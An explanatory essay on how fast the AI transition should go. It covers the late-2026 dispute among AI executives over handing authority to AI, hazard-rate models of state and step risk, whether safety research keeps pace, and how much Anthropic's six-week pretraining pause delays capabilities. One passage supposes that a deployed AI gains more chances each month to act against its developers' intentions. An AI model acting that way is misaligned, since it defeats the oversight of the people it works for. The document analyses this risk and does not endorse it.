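The question became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. They argue that refusing becomes irrational, or even unethical, if AI can clearly prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can. Supporters compare this to driving, which they think people should do much less once driverless cars are safer.

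*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) also reports what three AI executives have said about handing over control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but he also said there would be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

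Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios, which published both articles, stood by its reporting.

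As Castro notes, the two sides may be closer than they sound. None of the executives in the dispute argued for government by AI, and all their companies sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised. Amodei compared the argument from speed to the old case for autocracy, and said that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination.

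His distinction is clear for a car and for a parliament, but much less clear for cases in between. An AI that ranks patients for surgery or decides which benefit claims look fraudulent is completing a task, but it is also exercising considerable power over people's lives. The boundary becomes harder to maintain as AI makes decisions faster. If an official takes ten minutes to check each decision, checking 1,000 decisions a day takes 21 full-time staff. If AI makes 100,000 a day and the office still has 21 people, each decision gets six seconds. At that speed, nobody could seriously claim that the officials were making the decisions, even if the law still treated them as the decision-makers.

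The parts of government that rely on people talking and arguing with each other may be harder to automate than the paperwork. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even artificial general intelligence wouldn't allow a bureaucracy to do without people. If so, officials would keep their jobs, and human delays would still make government lag behind faster technology.

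The alternative is to slow the technology to a speed that people can manage. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of governments and AI companies, decide how fast frontier AI should advance. This would give the decision a legitimacy that no company can claim, but assemblies are slow too. France's citizens' convention on climate held seven sessions over about nine months in 2019 and 2020. At the recent rate, METR's time horizons would roughly quadruple in that time, so such an assembly would have to ask for a pause before settling the right pace.

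## Does a faster transition raise or lower the total risk?

A pause would give people time to catch up with AI, but other dangers, such as nuclear war, would continue while they waited. Whether a slower transition is safer therefore depends on whether danger builds up with calendar time, with the amount of thinking, or with progress.

### Adding up a hazard

If the hazard rate at time $t$ is $h(t)$, the chance of a catastrophe by time $T$ is

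$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right)$$

The integral is the cumulative hazard. The earlier calculation about upheavals used the same formula with a constant rate. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month. Over a year the cumulative hazard is 0.12, but the probability of catastrophe is about 11%, slightly below 12%, because later months add risk only if the world has survived the earlier ones.

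*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a limit of this size. Each AI company might have to keep its existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) below 1% a month. This rule would limit how fast risk accumulates but not the total. A company that stayed at the limit would run a total risk of about 16% over 18 months and 70% over ten years.

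Suppose AI could go from its present level to far beyond human ability in either 2 years or 20. If the risk is 0.1% per calendar year, the total risk is 0.2% over 2 years and about 2% over 20. If each advance in capability instead carries a fixed risk, however long it takes, the total risk is the same for both transitions.

If the hazard is 0.1% per subjective year, the risk also depends on why the short route is short. If it is short because there are more minds, all running at human speed, it contains 2 subjective years and the risk is 0.2%. If everything, including the minds, runs ten times as fast, it contains 20 subjective years and the risk is 2%, the same as on the long route. But if minds run 100 times as fast and progress is only ten times as fast, because the minds have to wait for experiments, the short route contains 200 subjective years and the risk is 18%.

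### State risks and step risks

Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk in *Superintelligence*. A state risk builds up for as long as some condition lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries have nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from going through a change and ends when the change is complete. He compares a step risk to crossing a minefield, where running doesn't make the mines any less dangerous.

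AI involves both state risk and step risk. In Gan's model, an AI in use creates state risk because it has more chances each month to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger AI creates step risk, which depends on how far capability advances. Slowing down therefore adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, unless people use the time to make the step safer.

Take a state risk of 0.1% a year, which ends when the transition does, and a step risk of 5%. A 20-year transition has a total risk of

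$$1 - e^{-0.02} \times 0.95 \approx 6.9\%$$

and a 2-year transition has a total risk of about 5.2%. The fast path is safer. If haste doubles the step risk to 10%, however, the fast path's total rises to about 10%. It doesn't take a doubling to reverse the result, since the fast path loses its advantage once haste raises the step risk from 5% to 6.7%.

The case for hurrying also depends on which state risks the transition would end. Natural disasters add little to the case. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, or about 0.002% over 20 years. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are much more serious risks, but an earlier transition helps only if advanced AI makes them less likely.

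Step risk might rise gradually with speed. If each dangerous experiment has the same risk however many others are under way, doing them sooner doesn't change the total step risk. But if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, faster growth raises the total. In the newer version of their paper, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate may be finite in this case, but is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

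The table applies this to the example. In the last column, the cumulative hazard from the step doubles for every tenfold increase in speed.

| Length of transition | Total risk if step risk stays at 5% | Total risk if step risk rises with speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 20 years | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 10 years | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| 5 years | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| 2 years | 5.2% | 9.9% |

On the last column's assumption, the safest transition takes about 16 years, but its risk is only slightly below that of a 20-year one.

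People can also change the step risk directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the probability of disaster depends on how developers build AI, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice throw. In the example, a year's delay adds about 0.1 percentage points of state risk, so it is worthwhile if a year of safety work lowers the step risk from 5% to below about 4.9%. That seems easy to achieve. People who think the present world is much more dangerous would need a larger reduction in step risk to justify the delay.

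### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the most developed argument that faster progress is safer. In their simplest model, the hazard rate $\delta(A)$ depends only on the level of technology, $A$. They add up the hazard over levels of technology instead of years:

$$\text{cumulative hazard} = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{dA/dt}\,dA$$

Crossing a dangerous range of technology twice as fast halves the risk from that range, because the yearly hazard applies for half as long. Suppose a range has a hazard of 0.5% a year and takes 20 years to cross. Its cumulative hazard is 0.1, and doubling the speed cuts it to 0.05. People living at the time might still think acceleration had made things worse, because the danger arrived sooner.

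Moving faster helps only if the hazard falls towards zero over time. If it doesn't, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed. Stopping progress doesn't help in this model either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Each year might be safer than now, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks kept happening, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

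To explain why the hazard might fall, they add a government that can give up some consumption for safety. The hazard rate becomes

$$\delta = \bar{\delta} A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ sets the scale and $x$ is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. If technology doubles and $x$ stays the same, the hazard doubles. If people cut $x$ by 29%, the hazard stays constant and consumption still rises by 41%. If they halve $x$, consumption stays where it was and the hazard halves. An extra dollar matters less to richer people, who also have more to lose, so they should choose more safety. The hazard then rises at first and falls later, and acceleration brings the safer period forward.

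A 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), however, uses models of this kind to argue that if societies care more about safety as they get richer, safety may now deserve more weight than speeding up science.

The effect of a faster transition on total risk depends largely on whether governments respond as the model assumes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a world run by AI in which nobody reduces the danger and faster growth raises the hazard rate. That result follows from an assumption that risk rises with consumption, and it doesn't show how likely a response is. Rivalry could also prevent governments from responding. In a forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader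 pointed out that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology.

According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model, arguing that technology rather than consumption probably drives the worst risks. In the current model, better technology directly raises the hazard unless policy offsets it, which answers this objection.

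The argument fits a transition driven by economic growth better than one driven by faster minds. If output doubles several times before AI becomes dangerous, governments will be richer and can afford more caution. If AI becomes dangerous while the world economy is still growing by 3% a year, they will be hardly richer than they are now when they face the danger.

### What fixes humanity's end date?

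Faster progress can change how much of the future people get to enjoy, even if it doesn't change the chance of survival. In *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, Ord draws humanity's future as a curve showing how well things are going at each moment. The total value is the area under the curve from now until humanity ends. Bringing all progress forward by a year moves the curve a year to the left, but the effect on the total depends on whether humanity's end also comes a year earlier.

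Suppose life is worth 1 unit a year now and would be worth 100 units a year just before humanity ends. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance because of an asteroid, advancing progress by a year replaces one year at the present level with one at the final level, for a gain of 99 units. If humanity ends on reaching some fatal technology, advancing progress by a year also brings the end a year sooner. Humanity then loses a year at the present level without gaining one at the final level, so the total value falls by 1 unit.

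Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model allows a third outcome, in which progress gets humanity past the danger and extinction may never happen. Some causes of extinction depend on progress, while others would come at the same date regardless, so the value of a general speed-up depends largely on which kind is more likely to end humanity. This is a weak reason to speed up or slow down progress as a whole, and a better reason to favour the kinds of progress that make extinction less likely.

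### Does safety research keep up?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. To show how badly it can otherwise fail, they suppose the hazard is $A_t x_t$, where $x_t = (1+t)^{-2}$ represents safety measures that improve on a fixed calendar schedule. If technology grows as $A_t = (1+t)^{0.5}$, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

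Many people fear that AI will speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it. Laws and treaties do not speed up along with capability research, as the last section described. The usual reply is that safety research can speed up too. Lifland and colleagues want to allow progress when it is safe, partly because it gives people more time with capable AIs that can work on safety and improve institutions.

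Whether a faster transition raises or lowers the total risk depends mainly on how much safety knowledge exists when each level of capability arrives. If AI speeds up both capability and safety research tenfold, each level arrives with as much safety knowledge as it would have without the speedup, and people spend less time exposed to state risks. If capability research speeds up tenfold but safety research only threefold, each level arrives with 30% as much safety knowledge as it would have without the speedup.

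That loss can raise the hazard more than proportionally, because Gan measures safety knowledge by how many times it halves the hazard. In his scenario, the final AI's hazard would be about 57 times a limit of roughly 1% a month, so meeting the limit would take 5.8 halvings. Only 30% of the knowledge would provide about 1.7 halvings, reducing the hazard by a factor of about 3.4 instead of 57.

With all of a lab's computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts the risk of catastrophe at 75% if AI goes at full speed from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts, which takes about 18 months. If the lab first spends six months on safety alone, with a state risk of 1% a month, the total risk falls to about 32%. If safety research is a tenth as productive, the total falls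 only to 72%, and if it achieves nothing, the total rises to 76%.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these units, and Gan's figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the percentages matter less than how widely they vary. Growing computing power also helps. It quadruples each year in the scenario, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. But a lab that has paused also reaches each later level of capability with more computing power, so it would advance faster than before if it went back to using half for capability research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes this effect in a version of the same model.

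Safety research needn't slow AI development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that taking computing power from customers for safety research, and using most of it early, cuts the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any advance. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. Among the rules he tests that impose the same loss on customers, the best one that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

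### Six weeks or three days?

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment.

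Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that when the AI Futures Project modelled the effect of losing this time, dangerous capabilities were delayed by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the estimate is about right, the lab makes up roughly 94% of the lost time.

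Six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run, while 2 to 3 days is the delay to the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which depends on everything the lab learns in the meantime. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the postponement covers only pretraining, not the rest of Anthropic's research. Researchers can keep looking for better methods, and chips reserved for the training run can do other work.

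Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that a measure slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as labour or computing power, or makes developers use their inputs less efficiently. Postponing a training run mostly changes the order in which a lab uses its inputs. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a lab that waits six weeks has about 17% more of it for the run. The lab can also use any better training methods found by then, an effect that annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls an algorithmic overhang.

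AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes the two extremes. In one, a lab that resumes work catches up to where it would have been, so the pause causes no lasting delay. In the other, progress restarts at the old rate, and a six-week pause leaves the lab six weeks behind. The AI Futures Project's estimate is very close to full catch-up, which is plausible if only one activity pauses but much less plausible if all research stops.

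A shorter delay can have a larger effect if it is repeated. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland reports that repeating this wait throughout the transition would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait lengthens every cycle of AI improving AI, but by less than the full 14 days, because research continues with the previous model.

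Reducing an input for a long time does much more. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, the company starts at 64%, so it would have to cut that share by about three-quarters.

Anthropic's decision could still be worthwhile even though the delay is small. At a hazard of 1% a month, an extra 2 to 3 days adds less than 0.1 percentage points of state risk, so the decision lowers the total if six weeks of work on security and alignment reduces risk by more than that. Outsiders can't yet judge that work. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

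A long delay by one careful company could be worse than no delay if a careless rival took the lead. Another reader gave illustrative odds of success of about 80% for a careful developer and 60% for its rivals. If a delay raised the careful developer's odds to 85%, it would still increase the total risk if it made a rival more than 20 percentage points likelier to reach advanced AI first. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.
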